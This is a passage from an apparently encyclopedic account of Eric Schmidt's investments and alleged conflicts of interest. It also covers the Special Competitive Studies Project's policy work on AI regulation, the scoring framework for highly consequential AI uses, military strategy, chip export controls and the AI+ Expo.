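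Warren named two military contractors. Duality Technologies, which makes encryption software, had won work from the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, while Schmidt was chair. The Revolving Door Project, a group that scrutinises government appointments, puts that contract at $14.5 million. The Air Force had also selected Rebellion Defense, a military software company, for contracts worth up to $950 million. Rebellion could expect to earn far less than that, because the Air Force chose dozens of companies to compete for orders under the same arrangement. Neither Warren nor the Revolving Door Project offers evidence that Schmidt took part in either award.

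She also pointed to $75 million that senators had put in their version of the fiscal 2023 NDAA to carry out the commission's recommendations. Javers had described this money as part of the act two months before Congress passed the legislation. The Revolving Door Project says the final law authorised the same amount.

Warren asked Austin ten questions, including whether Schmidt or any other member had received a waiver, whether officials had asked anyone to sell investments, and whether the department had known about Beacon and the holdings of Innovation Endeavors. These were the right questions for learning how officials had handled the conflict. The Pentagon clearly had to answer for the Defense Innovation Board, its own panel, but it was less clearly responsible for the commission, which Congress had made an independent body in the executive branch.

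Warren asked for a reply by 17 January 2023, but the Pentagon appears never to have published one. She also promoted a bill that would require agencies to publish ethics and recusal information about advisory committee members, according to her office's *Senator Warren Questions DoD on Former Google CEO's Conflicts of Interest* (2022). Congress has not passed the bill.

Two weeks after Warren's deadline, CNBC reported that Schmidt would join another statutory commission, this one on biotechnology and national security. Mammoth Times' *Google's ex-CEO Eric Schmidt tapped for federal biotech commission* (2023) carried the story, which said commission members could keep their biotech investments. Schmidt owned stakes in several biotech companies through First Spark Ventures. A person familiar with his thinking told CNBC that he would give all his net profits from First Spark to charity. Shaub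 called the new commission "a potential horror show" because Congress had again failed to include adequate safeguards.

### The CHIPS Act and America's Frontier Fund

In July 2023, the Tech Transparency Project, a campaign group that investigates technology companies, published *Eric Schmidt's Influence Machine Scored with the CHIPS Act*, a report on Schmidt's part in the CHIPS and Science Act. The report draws on White House meeting records, lobbying and campaign-finance disclosures, and emails from public-records requests.

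TTP showed that Schmidt had campaigned hard for the law. Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, said in 2019 that Schmidt had given him input on a $100 billion plan for technology research, which became a bill called the Endless Frontier Act. In April 2021 Schmidt and a group of former security officials urged President Biden to support the bill and to fund chip-making. Schmidt later told Nikkei Asia that the commission had "played a big role" in getting a larger version through the Senate. In July 2022 he called the legislation "vital" in a letter to the Wall Street Journal that did not mention his investments.

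The campaign probably affected the research half of the act more than the factory subsidies. The $52 billion for chips came from a separate bill that Cornyn and Warner introduced in 2020, although TTP treats it as a core part of the Endless Frontier Act. Schmidt himself encouraged exaggeration of his influence when he said at a commission event in September 2021 that his staff's work had "essentially enabled" a $200 billion change to a bill in Congress. Critics have quoted the boast as evidence of his power.

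The Schmidt Family Foundation held shares in several chip companies, including Nvidia, Micron and TSMC. TomorrowVentures, an investment firm Schmidt founded, owned nearly a million shares in the chip designer Navitas. TSMC and Micron later won grants of more than $6 billion each under the CHIPS and Science Act. Many pension and index funds also owned shares in these companies, and any gain on the foundation's shares belongs to the foundation rather than to Schmidt. Schmidt had a closer business connection to Steel Perlot, a company he chaired, which joined a $4 million investment in a chip start-up less than three weeks after Biden signed the act.

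TTP's most specific evidence concerns America's Frontier Fund (AFF), a non-profit venture fund for technologies such as chips. Jordan Blashek, who worked for Schmidt's philanthropic venture Schmidt Futures, incorporated it on 1 September 2021, a month before the commission closed. Gilman Louie, one of the commissioners, became its president, and Michèle Flournoy sat on its board as well as SCSP's. AFF listed Schmidt among its directors and main funders in a press release that it later removed. Its founders planned a fund with the departments of Commerce, Defense and Energy as its main clients, and expected $100 million in federal contracts by the end of 2023.

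According to White House records, Louie met Chris McGuire, an official in the White House science office, on 4 August 2021, after they exchanged emails about the fund. McGuire had previously worked for the commission, and Louie was still a commissioner. TTP also suggested that they had discussed the fund at Schmidt's private retreat in Montana that July, because McGuire referred to a conversation on the day the retreat began. AFF replied that none of its employees had attended. The August meeting is better evidence, and suggests that Louie was seeking White House support for a fund that hoped for government money while the commission was urging Congress to spend more in the same fields.

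AFF said it "did not lobby" for the CHIPS Act, although it paid a law firm at least $140,000 for lobbying in 2022. It also said it had neither applied for nor received money under the act, but did not say whether companies it supported might do so. In November 2022, New Mexico's investment council approved $100 million in public money for a fund that AFF managed. Schmidt's spokesperson told TTP that Schmidt had volunteered his time under administrations of both parties and "fully complied with all necessary disclosure requirements".

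### The Hillhouse investment and the trip to Beijing

In April 2024 the Tech Transparency Project (TTP) published a second investigation, *Eric Schmidt Cozies Up to China's AI Industry*, using tax filings, flight records and emails it had obtained under FOIA. It reported that the Eric and Wendy Schmidt Fund for Strategic Innovation, which now pays for SCSP, had invested nearly $17 million in Gaoling Feeder in 2019. A feeder fund collects money from investors and passes it to a larger fund, in this case one run by Hillhouse Capital, a Chinese private equity firm with many AI investments. According to the latest tax filing TTP had, the Schmidts' fund still held more than $16 million in Gaoling Feeder.

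A Hillhouse spokesperson told Quartz that the money went into a global portfolio of publicly traded shares with no Chinese AI companies in it. Asked about past holdings, the spokesperson said the portfolio had never included "any pure AI companies". Because of the word "pure", that denial does not cover Alibaba and Baidu, which develop AI alongside much larger businesses and which TTP listed among the fund's investments. The reply is more persuasive about Yitu, a facial-recognition company whose technology Chinese police use. Hillhouse had led a funding round for Yitu, but its investment may not have come from the fund that held the Schmidts' money.

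Bloomberg had reported in 2023 that the Schmidt Family Foundation owned shares in Alibaba and Tencent. Schmidt's spokesperson said a third-party manager had chosen them. These holdings are embarrassing for someone who called China's AI plans a threat, but they do not suggest that he gave his advice for profit, since American restrictions on Chinese technology could have reduced their value. TTP's suggestion that Chinese AI companies may indirectly fund SCSP is also far-fetched, because the fund's income in 2021 alone was about 24 times what it had put into Gaoling Feeder.

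The emails raise a more serious question about the rules, because the Justice Department says special government employees may not ask subordinates to spend official time on outside activities. In September 2019 a Schmidt Futures employee, copying Bajraktari, asked the commission's research director to suggest people Schmidt could meet about AI "in a personal capacity" during a trip to China. The research director was "happy to help out", and the Schmidt Futures employee then assigned tasks, including a page on interesting companies in Beijing.

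The government removed the names of the people given the tasks, so it is unclear how much of the work commission staff did. The request came from Schmidt's private office, and the emails do not show whether he knew about it. On the trip he met Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google China who invested in Chinese AI companies, and appeared at an event with Neil Shen, then the head of Sequoia Capital China. SCSP declined to comment and Schmidt Futures did not respond to TTP. An inspector general could have found out what the staff did, but there appears to have been no public investigation.

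### His companies and stakes in 2026

By late 2026 Schmidt was running companies in some of the fields SCSP writes about, as well as investing in them.

| Field | Schmidt's interest | What SCSP has supported | How close the match is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military drones | Perennial Autonomy | Armed forces that combine people with uncrewed machines | Same type of product |
| Data centres and energy | Bolt Data & Energy | More electricity for AI | Same need |
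| AI laboratories | Anthropic, Mistral AI, Reflection AI, World Labs | A national programme to build AGI | Depends on which companies take part |
| Quantum technology | SandboxAQ, as chairman | American leadership in quantum technology | General |
| Rockets | Relativity Space, as chief executive | Defence technology and advanced manufacturing | General |

In September 2026 the Pentagon announced the winners of the second round of its Drone Dominance Program. The Information's *Drone Startups Backed By Eric Schmidt and the Trump Family* reported that a Schmidt-backed company was among them, in a competition for $300 million in contracts. *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026) reported that the Pentagon planned to buy about 60,000 drones from the winners in total. SCSP had been arguing for such weapons since 2022, more than a year before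 Forbes reported in January 2024 that Schmidt had started a drone company. By then Ukraine's use of cheap drones against Russia had persuaded many officials without SCSP's help, so SCSP probably deserves only a small share of the credit for the programme.

Schmidt's advice on energy matches his investments about as closely. Fortune (2026) described Bolt as a new company that would develop power and data-centre campuses in West Texas. In April 2025, Schmidt told the House Energy and Commerce Committee that the AI industry needed energy "in all forms, renewable, non-renewable, whatever". At an SCSP summit on AI and energy, he said he would rather bet on AI solving the climate problem than constrain AI. A company that builds powered sites for data centres would benefit directly if officials took this advice. But he gave it before Bolt's launch became public, and most large AI companies were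 asking for the same thing.

SCSP's ideas are less closely connected to Schmidt's other companies. Hong (2026), in *Eric Schmidt is reportedly at odds with Google cofounder Sergey Brin*, identifies him as chief executive of the rocket maker Relativity Space. More public money for defence technology might help Relativity, but it would also help its competitors. SandboxAQ, which works on AI and quantum technology, has spent $450,000 on federal lobbying since 2023, according to the Revolving Door Project. Schmidt can promote quantum technology through both SCSP and SandboxAQ, and tax law restricts SCSP's lobbying but not SandboxAQ's.

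Schmidt's stake in Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, is worth far more than any contract in the dispute. Bloomberg reported in October 2026 that he owned about 1% of the company. According to the story, which the Straits Times carried as *Former Google chief Eric Schmidt's 1% Anthropic stake* (2026), he invested tens of millions of dollars in 2021, when investors valued the company at $461 million. At the May 2026 valuation of $965 billion, 1% was worth nearly $10 billion. Some investors expected a valuation of $2 trillion when Anthropic went public, which would make 1% worth $20 billion. Schmidt and Anthropic declined to comment.

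The deals database MergerLinks dates that funding round to 28 May 2021, when Schmidt still chaired the commission. The final report had come out in March, so a stake in Anthropic cannot have influenced what he put in it, but he went on promoting its recommendations as chair for another four months. Anthropic disclosed his investment when it announced the round. He also did not need the commission to find the company. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Eric Schmidt's path to a $20 billion Anthropic windfall*, traces the investment to a personal introduction to Dario Amodei, later Anthropic's chief executive, whom Schmidt visited in 2018.

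### Did his interests shape the advice?

In 2023 Schmidt defended the role of people like himself by arguing that nobody outside the industry could understand what AI made possible (Hetzner 2023). He was partly right, since companies did much of the best research. Jeff Hauser of the Revolving Door Project told Bloomberg that the government had lost so much expertise that Schmidt had become "mind-blowingly influential". But the commission also had members from universities and research institutes, and Schmidt's expertise came from running Google. He did not need to invest in new AI companies to keep that expertise, and he could have stopped investing in them for the three years he served on the commission.

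His supporters can also point to bipartisan agreement. A Republican chairman appointed him, members of both parties backed the commission's proposals, and a member at a congressional hearing described the commission as a "bipartisan whole-of-government effort". This is good evidence that people with no stake in Schmidt's companies found the proposals sensible, but weaker evidence that the commissioners gave neutral advice, because members of Congress chose from ideas and draft bills the commission had prepared. The other commissioners were an imperfect check, since four of them had conflicts of their own.

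Jack Poulson, a former Google researcher who runs the non-profit group Tech Inquiry, told Javers that any tech billionaire in charge of such a commission would answer "give my investments more money". Not all of the commission's advice fits that description. The commissioners asked for export controls on chip-making equipment, which threatened American suppliers' sales to China, and for large sums for university research. Schmidt had also called for more federal science funding in 2017, before the commission existed. Nolan (2025) reports in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt sounds the alarm over a 'Manhattan Project'* that he and two co-authors warned against such a project for superintelligent AI in March 2025. A crash programme might have brought public money to laboratories he had invested in, though it might also have put them under government control.

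Schmidt's interests and his advice are hardest to separate on regulation. The commissioners had proposed few binding limits on the use of AI. In December 2021, with the commission closed and SCSP two months old, Schmidt said the government should "wait until something bad happens" before regulating, because rules would slow American companies while China pressed ahead. An investor in AI companies would benefit from that policy, but someone with no investments who feared losing to China might recommend it too. In 2010, in remarks that CNBC reproduced, Schmidt had himself complained that lobbyists wrote American laws and said that if established companies write them, "the incumbencies will benefit".

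## 2023 and 2024: generative AI, regulation and defence

SCSP spent its first year widening its work beyond AI, but the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 brought its focus back to AI. In response, it set up a task force on generative AI, systems that produce text, images, sound or computer code on request. The chairs were Andrew Moore, a former commissioner, and Tom Mitchell, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. They consulted some of the companies that build the largest models. By September 2023 all six of SCSP's panels were writing about generative AI.

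### The generative AI report

SCSP published *Generative AI* (2023) on 12 September. It opens with a part on strategy, followed by six memos to the President, Congress and senior officials. The staff disclosed that they had used ChatGPT, Bard and Claude to summarise research, suggest wording and look for counterarguments, and that people had checked the results.

The report's main idea is "innovation power", which Bajraktari defined as the ability to invent, adopt and integrate new technologies. SCSP argued that generative AI changes how innovation happens, because scientists and programmers who work faster with AI can build better tools, including better AI, and the gains add up. It argued that the first country to master this would pull ahead in military strength, wealth and cultural influence.

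The evidence for this in 2023 came from individual workers. SCSP wrote that programmers could work up to twice as fast with AI, citing an experiment in which Sida Peng and colleagues timed programmers on a single task. That result falls far short of showing that a whole country would pull ahead and stay there. Schmidt himself told senators that cheaper models, many of them free to download, trailed the best ones by only 18 months to two years. If so, rivals can soon use much of what the leading country invents, and the advantage goes to whoever applies it.

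SCSP warned of disinformation, cyber attacks, biological threats and AI systems that do not do what their makers intend, and it compared the state of the world with the years before the First World War. It wanted the United States to lead in AI and also to prevent a destabilising arms race. The first aim can undermine the second, because a rival that sees America racing ahead has more reason to race too. SCSP proposed negotiating shared rules while keeping the lead, and wrote that the country must not be "paralyzed by a desire to eliminate every risk".

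The economy memo called for more computing power, better data and more skilled people, much as the commission had. In the foreign policy memo, SCSP asked the State Department to promote American and allied technology platforms abroad. In the defence memo, it asked for a unit to experiment with AI models, for models that could interpret military language, and for a system that would break an officer's request into steps and find the right tools and data for each. In December 2025 the Pentagon took a simpler approach for everyday work and gave its staff access to a version of Google's Gemini.

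SCSP's memo *Governance of Generative AI* (2023) treated elections as the most urgent concern. SCSP expected fake images and audio to threaten trust in democracy within 12 to 18 months, a period in which more than a billion people would vote. It proposed a voluntary code for companies, a federal agency to warn the public about fakes, and a legal requirement for platforms to support labels showing whether AI had made or altered content. Some fakes did appear, including calls in January 2024 that imitated Biden's voice and told New Hampshire Democrats to stay away from the primary. But Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated during that year's major elections, so SCSP seems to have overestimated how quickly the problem would grow.

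SCSP also wanted restrictions on TikTok to take effect by the start of 2024. Congress passed a law that April requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or face a ban, but set the deadline after the election.

SCSP proposed a Forum on AI Risk and Resilience under the G20, the group of large economies, with China as a member. Companies whose models exceeded a threshold of computing power would also have votes. Members would agree on standards and review how each country's regulators applied them, as the Financial Stability Board does in banking, but the forum could not make binding rules. SCSP reasoned that if China stayed outside, it might organise a rival group with rules hostile to American interests. SCSP hoped that Britain's AI safety summit in November 2023 would set up the forum, but twenty-eight countries, including China, signed a general declaration there instead.

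### Options for an AI authority

Since 2022 SCSP had argued that each sector's regulator should handle AI in that sector, because the same software can be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another. The Food and Drug Administration, for example, would handle medical AI because it understands medicine. Regulators would concentrate on the uses with the largest effects, good or bad, and voluntary codes and independent audits would cover much of the rest.

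This leaves gaps between sectors, and regulators might apply different standards to similar tools. SCSP's *AI Governance Authority Options Memo* (June 2023) compares ways to add a central body that would help regulators agree on which uses are "high consequence" and receive AI tools that companies submitted for review. This body could sit in one of three places.

A new independent agency would build expertise and could see problems that cross sectors. It would also cost the most to set up and might draw work away from regulators who know their industries better.

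An office inside an existing body, such as the Commerce Department or the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), would be quicker and cheaper, and could use its host's legal powers. But the host might steer the office towards its own priorities, and other agencies might not trust it to be neutral.

A White House office would be better placed to coordinate other agencies. It could not regulate companies directly, so sector regulators would still do that. SCSP added that the White House could not force independent agencies such as the FTC to follow its guidance. That objection has weakened since February 2025, when Trump ordered independent agencies to submit their significant rules to the White House for review.

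SCSP then compared four ways to staff the authority, any of which could work in any of the three places.

| Staffing | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent employees | Builds the government's own expertise, with fewer conflicts of interest | High salaries, and staff may lose touch with industry |
| Small core and visiting fellows from companies and universities | Up-to-date knowledge at lower cost | Fellows may take competitors' secrets home, and they leave quickly |
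| Small core and outside experts on contract | Cheaper still, and experts keep their jobs | Too few hours for difficult reviews, and many experts may have conflicts |
| Small core and a federally funded research centre | Lasting expertise close to government, with costs shared among agencies | May not save money, and outside clients could create conflicts |

SCSP did not choose between these arrangements, but it warned that most of them could produce slow, layered reviews in which the sector regulator rubber-stamped the central body's decisions. In the memo, SCSP also listed conflicts of interest as a drawback of using visiting fellows and contractors. The commission had itself relied on people who kept their jobs at technology companies.

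### The framework for "highly consequential" uses

Telling regulators to focus on the most important uses does not help unless they can identify them. In November 2023 SCSP and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (JHUAPL), a research centre that works mainly for the government, published a method for doing so. SCSP and JHUAPL's *Framework for Identifying Highly Consequential AI Use Cases* (2023) has four steps:

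1. The regulator makes a quick check for foreseeable harms or benefits that could be significant. If there are none, the process stops.
2. The regulator lists the harms and benefits and scores each one. The framework groups them into ten matching pairs of categories, such as "privacy loss" and "privacy protection".
3. The regulator uses the scores to decide whether the use is highly consequential. If it is, the regulator chooses what to do, which could mean a ban, safeguards or even a subsidy.
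4. The regulator repeats the assessment from time to time, because both the system and the way people use it may change.

SCSP and JHUAPL also recommended a public registry of the uses that regulators had assessed, with exceptions for national security and trade secrets, so that people could object or report new problems.

Each harm gets eight scores, usually from 1 (low) to 5 (high). Four measure severity: how badly the harm affects people, how many it affects, whether it falls mainly on one group, and how long it lasts. The other four measure likelihood: how probable the harm is, how often it would happen, how hard it is to detect in time, and how hard it is for people to opt out. The regulator adds up each set of four, divides each total by the maximum of 20, and multiplies the two results. It scores benefits the same way but uses only two likelihood scores, for probability and frequency.

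SCSP and JHUAPL list employment discrimination as a harm and fairer access to jobs as a benefit, but they do not work through a hiring example. For software that ranks job applicants for several large employers, the calculation might look like this, using illustrative scores.

| | Severity or impact | Likelihood | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination against applicants | (4 + 4 + 5 + 3) ÷ 20 = 0.80 | (3 + 4 + 4 + 5) ÷ 20 = 0.80 | 0.64 |
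| Fairer access to jobs | (3 + 4 + 3 + 2) ÷ 20 = 0.60 | (3 + 4) ÷ 10 = 0.70 | 0.42 |

The harm scores high partly because rejected applicants rarely learn why they were rejected and cannot easily avoid the software. A regulator would probably call this use highly consequential and then decide whether to require measures such as regular tests for bias. It could compare the software with human recruiters, who also discriminate. After a year or two it would check whom the employers had hired.

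A weakness of this method is that the same hiring software could pass or fail depending on how many irrelevant harms someone lists, because SCSP and JHUAPL suggest averaging the harms within each category. Discrimination in hiring falls under "opportunity loss", along with discrimination in housing, insurance and education, which hiring software barely affects. The category averages 0.64 if the regulator scores only hiring, but 0.19 if the regulator also gives the other three the lowest possible score, 0.04 each.

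SCSP and JHUAPL partly allowed for this. Regulators may weight the harms differently, and a single serious harm can be enough. They also warned that a 4 is not exactly twice a 2, though multiplying the scores treats it as if it were. The scores are most useful for making officials write down their reasons, and less useful for comparing systems. The framework leaves each regulator to set the threshold.

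The European Union's AI Act instead lists high-risk uses, including recruitment software. Companies can check in advance whether a list covers their products, but legislators have to keep it up to date. SCSP and JHUAPL preferred a more flexible approach, under which a company could not be sure how its product would score until a regulator had assessed it.

### What Schmidt and Bajraktari told the Senate

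In the autumn of 2023 Senator Schumer and three colleagues held private meetings with experts, called the AI Insight Forums. *Written Statement of Ylli Bajraktari* asked for several things the commission had already proposed, including $32 billion for AI research outside defence, the computing resource for researchers and a technology council under the Vice President. It also asked for a commission on automation and the future of work, more H-1B visas, and an office to analyse how the United States compared with its rivals in technology. It repeated SCSP's position that existing regulators should act first, on the most consequential uses, and that a central authority could fill the gaps later.

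In *The AI-Enabled Future of U.S. National Security*, Schmidt concentrated on the spread of powerful models. He predicted that models would become 1,000 to 10,000 times more powerful within a decade. He wrote that developers usually added safeguards at the end of training and that a skilled attacker could apparently remove them. He thought some safety tests were too dangerous to publish. He wanted capability thresholds so that people would "stop and consider how to handle this new capability" when a model crossed one. He also expected AI agents, which carry out tasks on a person's behalf, to fall under the same laws as people, with their owners held responsible.

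Schmidt had sounded more hostile to government six months earlier. On NBC's *Meet the Press* in May 2023, he said industry should define the "reasonable boundaries" for AI. Fortune reported that he feared early government rules would be too restrictive and preferred an agreement among the main companies to avoid "a race to the bottom". He conceded that the government could later put a regulatory structure around what the industry had worked out.

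Schmidt, Bajraktari and SCSP's staff all thought that most uses of AI needed no new rules and that the worst ones needed some. Schmidt wanted the companies to set the limits, while SCSP wanted regulators to set them, with enough experts hired to do it well. An agreement among companies is weak protection against a race to the bottom, because each company gains by breaking it unless someone can enforce it.

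Schmidt's thresholds are harder to fit into SCSP's system. A sector regulator starts with a use, such as hiring or medical diagnosis, but a threshold applies to a model before anyone has chosen a use for it. A model that could help someone design a biological weapon belongs to no single sector, and if its developer has published it for anyone to download, no regulator can take it back. SCSP's central authority could have dealt with such cases, but SCSP treated creating one as a longer-term option.

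By January 2025 SCSP had moved closer to Schmidt's earlier view. *AI Governance* (2025), its memo to the President, calls for a "minimalist regulatory approach". It still asks regulators to concentrate on highly consequential uses and cites the 2023 framework, but it drops the central authority and an earlier proposal to legally require companies to disclose information about their models and training data. Most of the memo is about removing obstacles, through faster permits for power lines and chip factories, quicker approval for important AI products, and resistance to foreign rules that burden American companies. Its main new protection is an FTC officer for children's safety online, who would use existing staff and develop voluntary standards with companies.

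SCSP also wrote that states could experiment with their own AI laws and that Washington could override them if they went too far. Trump went further in December 2025, when he ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Overriding state laws would leave people with less protection unless Congress replaced them with a national law, which SCSP's memo did not propose. SCSP wrote the memo for an incoming administration that opposed regulation, so it may reflect what SCSP's staff thought the White House would accept as much as what they believed themselves.

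### Offset-X and the Taiwan wargames

In May 2023 SCSP published a military strategy called Offset-X. An "offset" is a way to make up for an enemy's larger forces with better technology. The United States relied on nuclear weapons for this in the 1950s, and on stealth aircraft and precision-guided weapons from the 1970s. Robert Work, an SCSP board member, had led a third attempt at the Pentagon from 2014, based largely on AI and robotics.

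Schmidt told the Senate that Offset-X has three main parts. American forces would spread out and work as a network so that an enemy could not cripple them by hitting a few large bases or ships. People and machines would fight together, with networked drones helping every soldier. The armed forces would also write and update software quickly enough to stay ahead of any opponent.

Schmidt drew on his visits to Ukraine, where he had seen that troops who gathered in one place were soon found and attacked. He wrote that a $5,000 drone could destroy a $5 million tank, and that drones should be able to replace most tanks and even artillery. The war does not support his description of networked drones as "nearly invincible". In May 2023 the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, estimated that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month, many of them to Russian jamming. Jamming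 is a particular problem for Offset-X, because scattered units depend on their network to fight together. Drones that can find their own targets would be less vulnerable to jamming, but they raise the questions about testing and control that the commission had left unsettled.

Schmidt told the senators that he had invested in some of the AI companies he mentioned. He did not mention any business interest in drones. Two months later, Forbes reported on his drone company.

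He thought governments were unlikely to agree on limits for robotic warfare but could probably agree to keep meaningful human control over it. He also repeated the commission's goal of an "AI-ready" Pentagon by 2025 and wanted leaders to hold accountable any part of the department that missed its targets for using AI in logistics, training and experiments.

SCSP tested some of these ideas in 2023 in wargames with the RAND Corporation, the research institute that Matheny now led. The games simulated a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, and the players looked for ways to defend the island with new technology, especially from commercial companies. That August, Ylber Bajraktari of SCSP and Jim Mitre of RAND argued that such technology could defeat a Chinese missile barrage and help save Taiwan.

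A wargame is good for finding out which weapons commanders would want and where a plan might fail. It is weaker evidence that the weapons would work, because the organisers must assume how well each one performs. SCSP and RAND had also set out to explore new technology, so the games do not show that Taiwan would gain more from buying that technology than from spending the same money on ordinary mines and missiles.

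### "Vision for Competitiveness"

In May 2024 SCSP tried to bring its work together in a single strategy, *Vision for Competitiveness*, modelled on NSC-68, a secret paper that Paul Nitze and other officials wrote for President Truman in 1950. NSC-68 described a world divided between freedom and Soviet communism and called for a large military build-up. Truman hesitated over the cost and approved its conclusions only that September, after the Korean War had begun. SCSP admired the paper's clarity and copied its structure, including a section on the "fundamental purpose" of the United States.

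In place of the Soviet Union, SCSP described an "Axis of Disruptors", a "tacit coalition" of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea that wanted to overturn the American-led order. It pointed to the help the other three were giving Russia in Ukraine, but acknowledged that the four distrusted one another and had come together mainly for convenience. Later events support that caveat. North Korea sent troops to fight for Russia in late 2024, but when Israel and the United States bombed Iran in June 2025, none of the other three came to its defence. The label is useful for describing how these countries trade weapons and evade sanctions, but it is a poor guide to whether they would fight together. NSC-68 is an awkward model here because it also tended to treat America's opponents as a single bloc.

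SCSP considered whether the United States should continue as before, withdraw from the world, or mobilise its technology, economy and armed forces together with its allies. It chose mobilisation and called success between 2025 and 2030 "critical". Besides AI, it wanted the country to lead in biotechnology, advanced networks, computing, energy and advanced manufacturing.

Much of this list came from SCSP's "national action plans" for individual technologies, which covered networks, computing, energy and manufacturing. The idea dated from 2022, when SCSP called for a body, or several working together, to coordinate government and business, analyse the competition and carry out a plan for each technology. SCSP had tried the method itself by bringing experts together to assess technologies.

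An ambitious goal of SCSP's 2024 strategy was to supply the electricity grid with power from fusion, the process that powers the sun. In December 2022 scientists at a government laboratory in California had for the first time got more energy out of a fusion reaction than their lasers delivered to the fuel, 3.15 megajoules from 2.05. But the lasers had drawn about 300 megajoules from the grid, roughly a hundred times what the reaction produced. Public money could speed up the research, but it could hardly make fusion a significant source of power by 2030, the end of the period SCSP considered decisive.

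SCSP warned about regulation, but it was also cautious about open-weight models. It pointed out that once a developer has released a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, nobody can withdraw the model or stop others from removing its safeguards. Still, SCSP credited open models with helping start-ups and university researchers, and feared that strict rules would hold back Americans while their rivals carried on. It also called for a national effort to reach AGI, which became the centre of its work later that year.

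A month after SCSP's report, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a long essay that became much better known. He too described AGI as a contest that the United States and its allies had to win, and he expected the government to take charge of building it. SCSP had published first, which suggests that Washington's technology and security specialists were moving in this direction without him. The two documents differ mostly in focus. Aschenbrenner argued that AGI was plausible by 2027 and that AI would soon take over AI research, so he treated almost everything else as secondary. SCSP gave no such date and spread its recommendations across factories, alliances, schools and immigration.

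## Summits, the AI+ Expo and ties to officials and companies, 2022 to 2026

SCSP held its first large event, the Global Emerging Technologies Summit, in Washington on 16 September 2022. Georgetown Public Policy Review's *Our Geopolitical Future Rests in the Hands of Technology* describes speaker after speaker warning about Chinese technology, as SCSP had in its first report four days earlier. Wendy Sherman, the deputy secretary of state, and Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, both spoke. Sullivan had also addressed the commission's summit in July 2021, where he called for a "third wave" of the digital revolution that would make new technologies work for democracies (*Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, 2021).

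### Sullivan's speech and the chip controls

The 2022 speech announced a change in the purpose of export controls. The government had previously used what Sullivan called a "sliding scale", staying only a couple of generations ahead of rivals in certain key technologies. As American products improved, companies could sell China older ones, so the gap stayed roughly constant. Sullivan (2022), in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, rejected this approach for technologies on which many others depend, such as advanced logic chips, which process information, and memory chips, which store it. For these, he said, "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible".

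Eighteen months before Sullivan spoke, the commission had recommended staying at least two generations ahead of China in chips. That wording allowed for a bigger lead, but Sullivan was in effect telling an audience full of the commission's former staff that their target was too low.

The chip controls that the Commerce Department issued three weeks later closely matched the speech. They covered both logic and memory chips and set limits that would not rise as the technology advanced. The limit on equipment for making logic chips was about 14 to 16 nanometres, a level TSMC had reached in 2015. By late 2022 TSMC was about to start production at 3 nanometres, four generations further on. If the controls worked, China would stay where it was and fall further behind as other chipmakers advanced.

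SCSP hosted this announcement, but there is no sign that it caused the policy. The government had already told Nvidia in late August that it would need a licence to sell its best AI chips to China, and rules as complicated as those of October take months to write. William Reinsch, a trade specialist, noted in CSIS's *Schrödinger's Cat Emerges from the Bag* that he had predicted the shift several weeks before the speech.

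Reinsch complained that Sullivan had ignored the cost to American technology companies, which rely on export revenue and which the government was counting on for innovation. He also doubted that allies would join controls on China as they had joined those on Russia. Sullivan had cited the Russian case as proof that controls could wear down an enemy's forces, saying that Russia was having to use dishwasher chips in military equipment. The precedent was weaker than he suggested, because Russia kept buying Western chips through third countries.

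### The growth of the Expo

In May 2023 SCSP added a second event, a national-security forum named after Ash Carter, a former defense secretary who had died the previous October. SCSP held another technology summit that September. In May 2024 it held the forum alongside a trade exhibition at Washington's convention center, the AI Expo for National Competitiveness, later called the AI+ Expo. Entry to the Expo is free. The forum, now called the Exchange, still takes place in the same building.

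| | May 2024 | June 2025 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered | Over 11,000 | No figure | Over 18,000 |
| Attended | Over 10,000 | Over 15,000 | No figure |
| Sponsors | 29 | 36 | No figure |
| Exhibitors | 156 | 156 or 176 | Over 200 |
| Speakers | Over 400 | Over 500 | Over 600 |

All of these numbers come from SCSP. The Washington Times (2024) reported the 2024 registrations on the opening day, and the other 2024 figures are in SCSP's 2025 press release *Datenna, Exiger, Divergent 3D, DSU / GOED, SAS Institute and AMD Join*. The first Expo was much bigger than planned. Less than three weeks before it opened, the organisers expected about 6,500 people, according to SCSP's *Microsoft, Google Join as Sponsors for First-Ever AI Expo for National Competitiveness* (2024).

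SCSP (2026) reported 176 exhibitors for 2025 in a release of 28 April 2026, but gave 156 a week later. The lower number is probably a mistake, since it is also the 2024 figure and someone may have copied it from an old release. SCSP also reported visitors from 84 countries in both years, which could be a coincidence or the same kind of error.

The figure of 18,000 for 2026 is the number of people who registered. It comes from SCSP's *Exhibit in 2027*, a sales page for the next Expo that most likely uses the previous year's totals. Registration was free, so some of those people will not have come. SCSP had told exhibitors beforehand to expect more than 20,000. On the same page, SCSP calls the 18,000 "key decision makers", although it lists students among the attendees and had set aside the Saturday of the 2026 Expo for families.

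### What happens there

Government agencies and companies both exhibit at the AI+ Expo. In 2026 they included Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon Web Services, the Department of Defense and the National Science Foundation, according to George Washington University's events calendar. The Department of Energy's national laboratories also took part. One of them, the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), planned to show an AI system that searches the scientific literature, proposes how a chemical reaction might work and runs calculations to test the idea, with people approving certain steps. PNNL's *AI+ Expo 2026* presents this work as part of the Trump administration's Genesis Mission.

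DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, sent its small business office to the AI+ Expo in 2025 (DARPA, *AI+ Expo*). Small companies often find it hard to enter defence contracting, and a free event where they can talk to the agency's staff gives them practical help.

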